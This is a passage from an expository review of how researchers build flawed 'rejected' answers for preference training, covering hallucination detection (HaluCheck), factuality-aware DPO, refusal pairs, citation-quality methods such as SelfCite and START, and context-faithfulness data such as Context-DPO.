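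The false answers may also be recognisable by their length and style. Pandit and colleagues report keeping them within 10% of the length of the true ones, but in the paper's three randomly chosen samples, the false answers have 29, 21 and 14 words and the true ones have 65, 39 and 54. Some of the true ones read like the end of an abstract ("our findings implicate"), whereas the false ones are flat statements. A model could learn to tell such answers apart without knowing any medicine.

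Giveaways of this sort have misled researchers before. The Brief's *Most hallucination detection methods exploit benchmark shortcuts* (2026) summarises Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu's tests of 22 detection methods. On standard benchmarks, the prompts contained the true answers, and a simple measure of text similarity detected falsehoods almost perfectly. Once the researchers controlled for this, most established methods did no better than chance.

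Sampled pairs can also differ in length, but there the preferred answer tends to be the shorter one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes pairing a model's more accurate answers with its less accurate ones. The accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so DPO can train the model to write much less. The remedy was to pair only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

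### Training HaluCheck

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, turned both collections into preference pairs, 9,000 from MedHallu and 8,000 from HaluEval. Each pair has a prompt containing the source text and the question, with the true answer as the chosen response and the invented answer as the rejected one. They used DPO on these pairs to train two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and named the trained models HaluCheck.

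Before training, they scored every false answer with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a document supports a statement. The score therefore measures faithfulness to the document, not factuality. By default, *MiniCheck* (2024) counts a statement as supported if it scores above 0.5. MiniCheck was also trained on constructed errors, many of them made by changing the document instead of the claim. GPT-4 wrote a document in which each fact in a claim depended on two sentences, then wrote another version without one of those sentences, so that it no longer supported the claim.

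In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the question is whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a cancer of the upper throat, and the reference answer is that the evidence is inconclusive. An invented answer that gives the treatment "a critical role" in preventing the cancer's spread scores 0.43, while an ordinary wrong answer, that chemotherapy has no role, scores 0.24.

*Teaching with Lies* drops every false answer that scored below 0.25 as too easy to spot. It sorts the rest from the lowest score to the highest, so training starts with poorly supported falsehoods and ends with convincing ones, an easy-to-hard ordering known as curriculum learning. The project page describes the reverse order, but the paper's algorithm and appendix both sort upwards.

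The 17,000 pairs seem to be the total before this filtering. MedHallu's false answers have a median score of 0.20 in the easy group, 0.27 in the medium group and 0.29 in the hard group, so the cut-off probably removed close to half of the medical pairs.

Some of the "falsehoods" in the last stage of training may be true, because MiniCheck counts an answer scoring above 0.5 as supported by the source text. They were still useful. Removing answers below 0.25 raised the 3B model's average score over the two collections by only about 0.01, but also removing those above 0.75 lowered it from 0.756 to 0.712. It is evidently worth controlling how convincing the false answers are, and Duong and colleagues made this an adjustable setting in SCOPE.

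### How well HaluCheck detects falsehoods

In the test, the model reads a question and one answer, and has to judge whether the answer is true or false. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the model flags. F1 here combines these two (it is their harmonic mean), unlike the word-overlap F1 used for LongFaith. These are the results for the 3B model:

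| Training pairs | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| MedHallu only | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| HaluEval only | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.767 |

Most of HaluCheck's apparent 26-point gain on MedHallu may come from the source text in its prompt, which gives it something to check the answer against. The untrained model's F1 and precision match, to the third decimal, those the MedHallu paper reports for the same model without the source text. With the text, the paper reports an F1 of 0.734. The comparison with GPT-4o has the same problem. HaluCheck's 0.759 is higher than the 0.737 GPT-4o scored without the text, but GPT-4o scored 0.877 with it.

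The gain on HaluEval is already small, and the HaluCheck paper lists the trained model's F1 as 0.753 in one table and 0.733 in another. If half of the test answers are false, F1 can be calculated from precision and accuracy, and the reported values give 0.733. F1 would then improve by less than one point, although accuracy still rises by 3.5 points.

Training on one collection transfers poorly. The model trained only on medical falsehoods has 59% accuracy on HaluEval, compared with 73% for the untrained model. It seems to have learned what MedHallu's false answers look like more than how to compare an answer with a text. Training on both collections fixes the problem for those two, but this is little evidence that the model would do well on a third.

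Pandit and colleagues also tested the 3B model on three other sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.3% on DROP (reading comprehension), from 56.1% to 62.5% on CovidQA and from 55.2% to 57.7% on PubMedQA. These gains are modest and the starting scores were low, since guessing would give about 50% if half the answers are false. MedHallu's questions come from PubMedQA, so only DROP and CovidQA really test unfamiliar material.

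The 1B model learned almost nothing useful. Its F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.108 before training to 0.664 (0.711 in the paper's prose), but its accuracy is only 0.527. On a balanced test, calling every answer false would give an F1 of 0.667 and an accuracy of 0.5. Judging by its precision and F1, the model flagged about 95% of the false answers and 91% of the true ones. On HaluEval, its accuracy of 0.468 is below chance.

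All of these numbers measure detection. Pandit and colleagues trained the models to prefer true answers to false ones, then tested a different skill, judging answers that someone else wrote. They don't explain how the training leads to that skill, and they didn't measure whether HaluCheck's own answers contain fewer falsehoods.

### Invented answers against ordinary failed ones

To see whether invented falsehoods make better rejected answers than sampled ones, Pandit and colleagues asked a language model the questions, kept its wrong answers and trained the same two models on those. The results on MedHallu were:

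| Model | Rejected answers | F1 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary failed | 0.691 | 0.772 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Invented | 0.729 | 0.845 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary failed | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Invented | 0.664 | 0.511 | 0.527 |

Both 1B models are near chance, so their rows can be set aside. At 3B, HaluCheck, which was trained with the invented answers, is 6.5 points more accurate than the model trained on ordinary failures. That difference is too large to be explained by chance variation in 1,000 test questions. HaluCheck's advantage in F1 may be understated, because the main results list it with the same precision and accuracy but an F1 of 0.759, which is close to what a balanced test would give. If that F1 is correct and the test was balanced, HaluCheck caught about 69% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 13%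 of the true ones, compared with 63% and 18% for the other model.

But the test favours HaluCheck, because the same pipeline wrote the false answers in both the training and test portions of MedHallu. HaluCheck was therefore trained on the style of error it later had to detect, while the other model was trained on a different style. A fairer test would use mistakes that models make without being asked to, and the paper doesn't include one.

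The order of training may also explain the difference. Pandit and colleagues compared their easy-to-hard schedule with random selection:

| Model | MedHallu F1, random | MedHallu F1, ordered | HaluEval F1, random | HaluEval F1, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluCheck 1B | 0.528 | 0.664 | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| HaluCheck 3B | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.753 |

The 3B model scores 0.694 on MedHallu with invented answers in random order and 0.691 with ordinary failed answers. Pandit and colleagues don't report whether they also sorted the ordinary failed answers by difficulty. If they didn't, the two kinds of rejected answer work about equally well, and the whole advantage of the sorted invented answers comes from the sorting.

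The effect of ordering looks large, but it is not backed by repeated runs. Oddly, the 3B model trained on randomly ordered pairs does worse on HaluEval than the untrained one (0.631 against 0.726). A run from hard to easy would have helped show whether starting with the easy pairs matters or whether any consistent order would do.

### Effects on what a model writes

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, used invented falsehoods to change the answers models give. They started with a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o mini label each answer as factual or not. They then prompted a language model to insert plausible false claims into factual answers, creating more pairs in which the rejected answer was false. They also swapped the answers in any original pair that preferred a false answer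 to a factual one. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

They also added a margin to the DPO loss and called the method F-DPO. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \, \Delta h] \big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false and 0 otherwise. They set $\lambda$ to 100. In ordinary DPO, the push on a pair starts at half its maximum strength and fades as the gap between the two log ratios grows. With the margin, the push falls to half strength only when the gap reaches 100, which is an enormous difference in likelihood. Training therefore keeps working on the factual-versus-false pairs long after it would otherwise have moved on.

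GPT-4o mini graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and anything below 5 counted as a hallucination. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate on five of the seven models tested. F-DPO lowered it on six, compared with no training. F-DPO's largest drop was on Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO lowered that model's rate to 30.2%. The one model F-DPO made worse was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

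GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o mini rates highly. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, doesn't depend on that judge. On its single-answer multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%. Chaduvula and colleagues varied the label swapping, the size of the margin, the amount of data and the pairs with two false answers, but they did not test the method without the invented falsehoods, so it is unknown how much those contributed.

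### When the model doesn't know the answer

HaluCheck's pairs include the source text in the prompt, so the model can check the answers against it, but many questions come without a text. Suppose that a model has never learned when a minor composer was born, and a training pair prefers the correct year to an invented one. The model can only memorise that date. Both answers are equally confident, so the pair doesn't teach the model to answer "I don't know". ORPO makes this worse because its imitation term directly rewards giving a specific year. Repeating such training over thousands of obscure facts may teach a model to guess.

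A model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it can answer from memory and what it can't, and models can partly detect it. When MedHallu let models reply "not sure" without seeing the source text, Qwen2.5-14B gave a definite verdict on only 28% of answers, and its F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.762. With the source text, it gave a definite verdict on 87%.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, brought declining to answer into the preference data. They ranked a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. To decide which two of the three to pair, they asked the model the same question several times and counted how often it was right:

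| Correct answers among the samples | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All | Correct answer | Refusal |
| Some | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| None | Refusal | Wrong answer |

Under this scheme, the usual pairing of a true answer with a false one suits only questions the model sometimes gets right. The model should learn not to refuse questions it always gets right, and to decline those it never gets right.

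Xu and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, wrong answers fell from 38.8% to 18.1%, refusals rose from 2.3% to 31.8%, and correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The model lost roughly one correct answer for every two or three wrong ones it avoided. That trade would be a loss in a pub quiz but might be acceptable in a hospital.

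The scheme also gives developers less reason to invent false answers. They have to sample the model's answers to find out which row of the table applies, and in the two rows that need a wrong answer, the samples already contain some.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, object that a model trained to refuse may become lazy, and that refusing hides the gap in its knowledge without filling it. They try to teach the missing fact instead. They argue that a model gets obscure facts wrong because a more common answer to the same type of question crowds out the right one. For example, Qwen ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its candidates when asked what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of.

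Their rejected answers fall between invented and sampled ones. They collect the model's most probable answers across many questions of one type, keep the 20 most frequent as a pool, and attach five of these at random to each question. The falsehoods are therefore the model's own habits, but it may never have given that particular wrong answer to that particular question. Training combines DPO with an imitation loss on the true answer, and it starts from base models, which have had no chat training. These are the accuracies on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts:

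| Model | Untrained | DPO only | Imitation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

DPO on its own made all three models worse on one set of facts. Liu and colleagues explain that when the true answer starts out very improbable, DPO widens the gap between the two answers by pushing the false one down further. On a second set, DPO alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%. On both sets, adding the rejected answers to imitation training helped every model in the table. The source of the false answers also mattered. Qwen3-4B reached only 24.8% on PopQA when they came from the most popular answers in the dataset instead of the model's own.

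Liu and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same PopQA questions, and they describe no held-out set, so the accuracies measure how well the models memorised answers, not whether they became generally more truthful. They also report no noticeable loss of other abilities, although Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1. Neither loss function rewards declining to answer, so the problem of guessing remains. On more than six in ten questions, Qwen3-4B still did not give the right answer after training.

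## Missing and wrong citations as the rejected side

An answer can be true and still cite the wrong source. *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023. The model was given several documents and asked where Bristol Palin, an American politician's daughter, went to school. It correctly answered that she attended West Anchorage High School and graduated from Wasilla High School in 2009, and it cited documents 1 and 3. Document 1 contains both facts. Document 3 describes Wasilla High School and mentions Palin's mother but not Palin herself, so that citation is superfluous.

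The same sentence could have gone wrong in other ways. The model could have cited document 3 alone, or a document that covers only one of the two schools, or nothing at all. A developer can produce each of these failures on purpose:

| Failure | A way to make the rejected answer | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Leave the citation request out of the prompt | To add a marker, whether or not it fits |
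| Wrong document | Write the sentence from irrelevant documents, or move a correct citation | To tell a supporting document from one on the same topic |
| Partial support | Delete part of the evidence that the statement needs | To cite all the evidence |
| Superfluous citation | Add nearby passages to a correct citation | To leave out what the statement doesn't need |

A model probably learns the least from pairs where the rejected answer has no citations, because it can tell the answers apart by whether they contain any number in brackets. LongFaith's uncited chains have this weakness. When both answers have citations, the answers differ in what those citations point to.

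In one older model, redundant citations were more common than unsupported ones. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer with citations and collected about 41,000 flawed answers from it. About 31% of these had redundant citations, and 23% had citations that didn't support the statement. The researchers ranked the answers by severity and used roughly the worst half as rejected answers for DPO, so the flaws are the model's own mistakes rather than deliberate insertions.

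### Measures of citation quality

The usual scores are citation recall and citation precision. A language model trained to judge entailment (whether one text implies another) reads the cited documents and the claim. Write $\phi(T, c) = 1$ if the documents $T$ together entail the claim $c$, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of statements for which $\phi(T, c) = 1$. When the documents do support the claim, a single citation $t$ counts as precise if

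$$\phi(\{t\}, c) = 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \phi(T \setminus \{t\}, c) = 0.$$

A citation counts as precise if the document supports the claim by itself, or if the other cited documents don't support the claim without it. The Palin sentence has a recall of 1 because its two documents together support it. Its precision is 0.5 because document 3 fails both conditions. Citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.67.

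These rules miss some faults. If two documents each prove the claim, both count as precise, even though one would be enough. *CiteEval* (2025) is stricter and has raters delete redundant citations as well as misleading ones. The entailment model outputs only yes or no, so a document that supports half of a sentence gets no credit. Recall falls both when a claim is false and when it is true but badly cited. *Citation Failure* (2025) separates these cases because better citations can fix only the second.

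A citation can also pass every test when the model didn't use the source, but wrote the sentence from memory and then found a document to match. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "citation faithfulness" for whether the model relied on the source it cites, and found that up to 57% of citations lacked it. Citation faithfulness differs from the faithfulness of an answer to its documents.

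### Sentences written from the wrong evidence

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, built 95,263 pairs in which each side is a single sentence. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues behind HaluEval.) They began by fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on 6,330 answers with citations. The pairs then came from about 27,000 questions, in these steps:

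1. The fine-tuned model answers a question from retrieved documents.
2. A second model, Self-RAG, labels which documents are relevant to the question and which ones support the sentences that cite them.
3. For each sentence whose cited documents are all relevant, the first model writes a good version from the supporting documents, continuing from the sentences before it.
4. The same model writes a bad version, either from irrelevant documents or under an instruction to make an error.

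An original sentence with full support yields two pairs, one with each kind of bad version. Any other original sentence yields one pair, whose bad version combines an error instruction with documents other than the supporting ones.

Of the three error instructions, one tells the model to ignore the evidence, another to mix up the people, things and relations in it, and the third to leave out important points. In the prompt's example of an omission, the good sentence lists peanut butter, jelly and bread as the ingredients of a sandwich, and the bad one leaves out the jelly.

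All three instructions make the sentence worse, but none covers its citation. Only the version written from irrelevant documents targets the choice of source, because its sentence agrees with a source that doesn't help to answer the question. Even in that version, a citation number in the rejected sentence may point to a document the sentence didn't come from, because the published algorithm stores both sentences with the original set of documents and Li and colleagues describe no renumbering.

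Training used a version of DPO that compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. It periodically returned to imitating the original cited answers to limit overfitting. Below, "correct" is the share of reference answers (for ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions) or reference claims (for ELI5, which asks for long explanations) that appear in the response.

| Training of Llama-2-13B | ASQA correct | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correct | ELI5 citation F1 |
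|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited answers only | 36.6 | 63.5 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| Then imitating the good sentences | 29.0 | 61.4 | 10.6 | 32.5 |
| Then preference pairs | 40.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 25.2 |

Training on the preference pairs clearly beat imitation on ASQA. On ELI5, imitation gave the best citations but the fewest correct claims, an early sign that citation quality and correctness don't always improve together.

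Sentences that ignore the evidence were the most useful errors. Removing them lowered citation F1 on ASQA from 71.2 to 67.3. Removing the omissions lowered it by 0.8 points and correctness by 1.4, while removing the mixed-up sentences changed nothing. Comparing whole answers instead of sentences gave a citation F1 of 67.1, so sentence-level comparison mattered about as much as the most useful error. The choice of loss mattered much less, as three alternatives to DPO scored between 70.5 and 70.9.

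None of these pairs deals directly with missing citations. Instead, after the model has answered, a rule gives each sentence without a citation the citation of the next sentence that has one. The rule doesn't check whether the cited document supports the sentence.

A developer can also create a rejected answer by keeping the text and changing the documents. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes medical reasoning with citations and replaces the documents with similar ones that don't support it. Because the wording stays the same, a model can't use fluency or medical vocabulary to detect the flaw. This was one of four kinds of flawed answer in the training set. The full system, which also searches repeatedly for better evidence, raised average accuracy on medical questions by 2.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 for Qwen3-8B over the strongest ordinary retrieval baseline. Those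 figures don't isolate the effect of the swapped documents.

### Removing documents and restoring the numbers

In PA-RAG, Wu and colleagues also removed documents, but their aim was to get answers that use everything relevant in the supplied documents. They gave ChatGPT up to five documents that all contained answers and used its response as the chosen side if it was complete and correctly cited. They then deleted some of the documents, had a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answer from the rest, and used the incomplete responses as the rejected side.

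A developer who generates the rejected answer from a prompt with some documents removed has to renumber its citations to match the full prompt. Suppose the developer removes documents 1 and 3 from a set of five. Documents 2, 4 and 5 become 1, 2 and 3 in the shortened prompt, so the model's citations of 1, 2 and 3 have to be changed back to 2, 4 and 5 before the answer goes into a pair whose prompt shows all five documents. Otherwise, the rejected answer would have wrong citations as well as missing facts, and training would discourage both.

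Renumbering doesn't remove all of the difference in citation quality. The entailment model gave every chosen answer perfect recall and precision, while the rejected answers scored about 70% to 78%. The two sides probably differ in style too, because ChatGPT wrote one and Llama the other. The pairs therefore mainly teach completeness, but they also teach citation quality and probably style.

Wu and colleagues used the model's own citation mistakes to make 22,525 separate pairs. An entailment model checks each citation in a complete answer. If the cited documents don't support the claim, the procedure tries other combinations of documents (there are 31 for five documents) until it finds one that does, then removes any document the claim doesn't need. The original citation becomes the rejected side and the corrected one the chosen side. The prompt includes the answer up to that point, so the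 two sides differ only in a few document numbers. This reverses the usual method, because the error comes from the model and the developer constructs the good answer.

Such pairs are precise, but they had less effect than fine-tuning on correctly cited answers. On ASQA, that fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's citation F1 from 25.7 to 72.8. Two rounds of preference training, on completeness and on ignoring irrelevant documents, brought it to 73.4, and the citation pairs then raised it to 77.2. Across three Llama models and four question sets, the citation pairs added between 0.9 and 3.9 points. The same entailment model was used to build the pairs and score the results, so part of this gain may come from fitting that model's scoring.

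### Keeping the text and refining the citations

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to rank citations without an outside judge. Their model answers questions about long documents and cites individual sentences. If a cited sentence really is the basis for a statement, removing it should make the statement less likely, and keeping only that sentence should leave the statement about as likely as before. Let $C$ be the full text, $E$ the cited sentences and $r$ the statement. The two effects are

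$$\begin{aligned}
\text{drop} &= \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E),\\
\text{hold} &= \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).
\end{aligned}$$

When the two are added, the terms for the full text cancel, leaving the reward

$$R(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The reward depends on what affects the model's own probabilities, so it comes closer than an entailment test to measuring the property that Wallat and colleagues found lacking. It probably gives little guidance on facts the model has memorized, because those stay likely whichever sentences are removed.

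For each statement, the model writes ten possible citations, about five of them distinct on average. The one with the highest reward replaces the original, a procedure called best-of-N selection. To keep this procedure from favoring long citations, the researchers exclude any citation over 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence. The answer with its original citations becomes the rejected side, and the same answer with the refined citations becomes the chosen side.

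One statement in a summary of a government report was supported by sentences 302, 303 and 306. The original citation listed 303, 305 and 306, so it missed 302 and included 305 unnecessarily. The refined citation listed the correct three sentences, but its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.578 compared with 0.547.

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a Llama-3.1-8B model already fine-tuned to cite, and trained it on 2,000 documents with questions. They used SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. Average citation F1 on five question sets rose from 73.8 to 77.9. Selecting among ten citations when answering, with no training, gave 77.5, so training produced about the same gain without the extra work for each answer. GPT-4o graded these results and had no part in building the pairs, which makes them more convincing than scores from the judge that chose the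 training data.

### Citing more instead of better

Refined citations tend to be a little longer than the originals, so a model trained on such pairs can lower its loss by citing more sentences without getting better at choosing them. Length balancing removes this shortcut. If the rejected answer cites fewer sentences than the chosen one, the researchers add random citations within 5 to 10 sentences of the existing ones. If it cites more, they delete some at random. Both sides then cite the same number of sentences, and the rejected side becomes partly a constructed negative.

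They tested the effect on HotpotQA. The last column gives the average length of a citation over all five question sets.

| Training of LongCite-8B | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Imitating refined citations | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 98.7 |
| Pairs with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| Pairs without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
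| Original preferred to randomly shifted citations | 40.5 | 50.5 | 41.6 | 88.8 |

Without balancing, citations became 83% longer and F1 fell below the starting model's. A small bias in the pairs caused this, even though the chosen side had the right answer text and mostly better citations.

Balancing reduced the problem, but citations still became about a quarter longer. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lengthened them further, to an average of 195 tokens, and F1 dropped to 64.4, no better than before training. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted too far from the data because there was no reference model to constrain it.

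For the last row, the researchers constructed the rejected answers without a reward or sampling. They moved each citation by 3 to 10 sentences and trained the model to prefer the original. The score fell by 22 points, even though citation length hardly changed. The researchers' explanation is that LongCite-8B rarely misses by a random distance, so learning to avoid that error doesn't help it. This is plausible, but it explains a lack of improvement better than a large loss. Starting from the refined citations instead of the originals made little difference, with an F1 of 42.3.

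### Pairs that vary one quality at a time

A model can learn to cite well by writing short, safe answers that omit most of the material. Huang, Feng and colleagues designed preference pairs to prevent this in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (2024). Their method, START, trains Llama-2-13B on its own output.

It begins with a warm-up in which the model answers a question from memory, splits the answer into separate claims and groups the claims at random. The model then writes a document around each group. Every claim has a known source, so the correct citations follow automatically. However, because the model invents the documents, false claims get citations as good as those for true claims.

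In the next stage, the model writes several answers to each question and the method scores them. An answer qualifies only if the cited documents support every statement. Among those, the best one covers the most claims and depends least on irrelevant documents. The model first imitates these best answers. DPO then compares each with two kinds of weaker sample:

- an answer with well-supported statements that covers little of the material
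- an answer that covers the material but has poor citations.

Both answers in the first comparison have good citations, so they differ in coverage, while both answers in the second have good coverage and differ in citations. A single overall score would not separate the two faults so clearly. The rejected answers are all sampled, but the developer chooses the fault by choosing which samples to pair.

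After three rounds of this, the results were:

| Training of Llama-2-13B | ASQA correct | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correct | ELI5 citation F1 | StrategyQA correct | StrategyQA citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 39.2 | 23.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 61.2 | 9.5 |
| Three rounds without pairs | 40.7 | 57.0 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 67.8 | 32.4 |
| Three rounds with pairs | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 58.2 |

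The pairs added 23 to 40 points of citation F1, far more than PA-RAG's citation pairs did. One likely reason is that PA-RAG's model had already learned to cite from nearly 59,000 corrected examples, whereas START's warm-up left citation quality very low. The entailment model again both selected the training data and scored the results. But human raters, who read 30 answers from each system, also found START's citations better than ChatGPT's. They judged 76.2% of START's statements fully supported, compared with 68.5% of ChatGPT's.

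### Whether citing makes answers truer

Experiments that change only the citations give the clearest evidence, and they show almost no effect on whether answers are true. In SelfCite, GPT-4o's average score for correct answers rose from 69.6 to 69.8. In PA-RAG, the citation stage changed the share of correct answers by between −0.4 and +1.1 points. This is expected because both sides of each pair make the same claims, so the loss doesn't favor true claims over false ones. Such training makes answers easier to check, but readers still have to check them.

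Methods that also change the text have mixed results. Li and colleagues' pairs raised correctness by 3.9 points on ASQA but only 0.5 on ELI5. In START, pairs improved correctness on two question sets, but on ELI5 the share of reference claims that answers covered fell from 11.9% to 9.6% while citation F1 more than doubled. Similarly, *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that Front, an earlier model trained to cite, had high citation scores on ELI5 but worse answers than some methods with weaker citations. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), the baseline did better on yes-or-no questions than the settings designed to improve citation.

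Some of these losses may be harmless. A model that answers from memory can state true claims that are not in its documents, and it gets credit for them under the usual correctness score. Song and colleagues therefore count only the reference claims that the supplied documents support. A model that has learned to write only what it can cite may lose points on the usual score because it leaves out true but unsupported claims. The ELI5 results for START don't show whether it lost points this way or because its answers lost useful content.

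LongCite-8B offers a more direct comparison because its developers also trained a version on the same answers with the citations removed. The version trained with citations scored 69.6 for correctness, and the one trained without them scored 67.6. This is weak evidence that learning to cite improves correctness, because the difference is small and the two scores come from different research teams.

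### What people and model judges prefer

Instead of constructing flawed answers, a developer could ask people or another model which of two cited answers is better, but these judges may reward citations whether or not they support the claims. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on answers from AI search systems, found that people preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, were more careful and clearly preferred relevant, correctly placed citations.

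Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 of the SciArena votes more closely. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, defined as

$$\sum_{s} p_s \log_2 \frac{1}{p_s},$$

with one term for each cited source $s$, where $p_s$ is that source's share of the answer's citations. Four citations to one paper have a diversity of 0, and four citations to four papers have a diversity of 2. The analysis also allowed for length, content and the models that wrote the answers.

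People preferred answers with fewer, more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. On ResearchQA, a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by experts, the corresponding differences were +11.7 and −6.5 points. Those experts also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the citations changed anyone's vote.

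Hou and colleagues then gave four open models the same answers without the sources. On SciArena, all four had a stronger preference for diversity than people did, at 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork, which was trained specifically as a judge, marked down answers with many citations by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant effect of citation count. On ResearchQA, none of the models showed the experts' strong preference against mismatched reference lists.

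The judges did penalize some kinds of damage. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in cited titles or changed the publication years, preference for the altered answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years lowered it more than future years did, even though future years are plainly impossible. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that the links led to the wrong papers, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points and had a significant effect on just two of the judges. Pairs labelled by such judges may therefore teach a model to write tidy references more than to cite the right source.

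In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), Ando and Harada used DPO to train five models, from Llama 1B to Mistral Large, on 1,206 pairs built from human choices. The models' agreement with human citation preferences improved by 5.76% on average, but a model could improve on this measure without getting better at finding the document that supports a claim.

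## Answers that ignore or misread the supplied documents

A model can be given the right document and still not use it. *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the Democratic candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. The model learned in training that the candidate was Joe Biden. The search system supplies a news story in which Biden has dropped out and Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, but the model still answers Biden. Zhang and colleagues call this contextual ignorance. The opposite failure, contextual overinclusion, occurs when a model takes its answer from an irrelevant document. If the search returns only an article about 1968, when Hubert Humphrey became the nominee after Lyndon Johnson stood aside, the model may answer Humphrey.

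The two failures are hard to fix separately because training against ignorance makes a model rely on its documents more, while training against overinclusion makes it rely on them less. Bi and colleagues trained only against ignorance in Context-DPO, while KnowPO trained against both. The reasoning chains that LongFaith generates without documents also come from memory, but they have other faults.

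### Altered facts in Context-DPO

To train against ignorance, Bi and colleagues needed passages that contradict what a model remembers. They started with facts that models were likely to know, about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages. From Wikidata, a public database, they took about 30,000 facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Kyiv, continent, Europe. They made the single-step pairs as follows:

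1. Replace the object with another of the same type, so that Kyiv's continent becomes South America.
2. Have GPT-4 write a passage of about 100 words that states the true fact.
3. Replace the true object with the false one throughout the passage, including its other names.
4. Use a sentence template to turn the false fact into the chosen answer ("Kyiv is located in the continent of South America") and the true fact into the rejected one.

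GPT-4 writes the passage before the false fact is inserted, because a model asked to describe Kyiv as a South American city might correct or ignore the error. For questions with two to four steps, the templates produce one sentence per step. The full collection, ConFiQA, has 6,000 single-step questions and 12,000 multi-step questions. Of the multi-step questions, 6,000 have one false fact and 6,000 have only false facts.

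The two answers about Kyiv have the same wording apart from the continent, so a model can't tell them apart by length or style. The passages are edited less cleanly. In one about the Indian film *Gully Boy*, the replacement step also changed the word "in", probably because IN is India's country code, so the passage now reads "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai". Another passage credits the music for *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer and then praises "Williams' music". Bi and colleagues class the answer "John Williams" as stubborn, their term for an answer from memory, even though the passage partly supports it.

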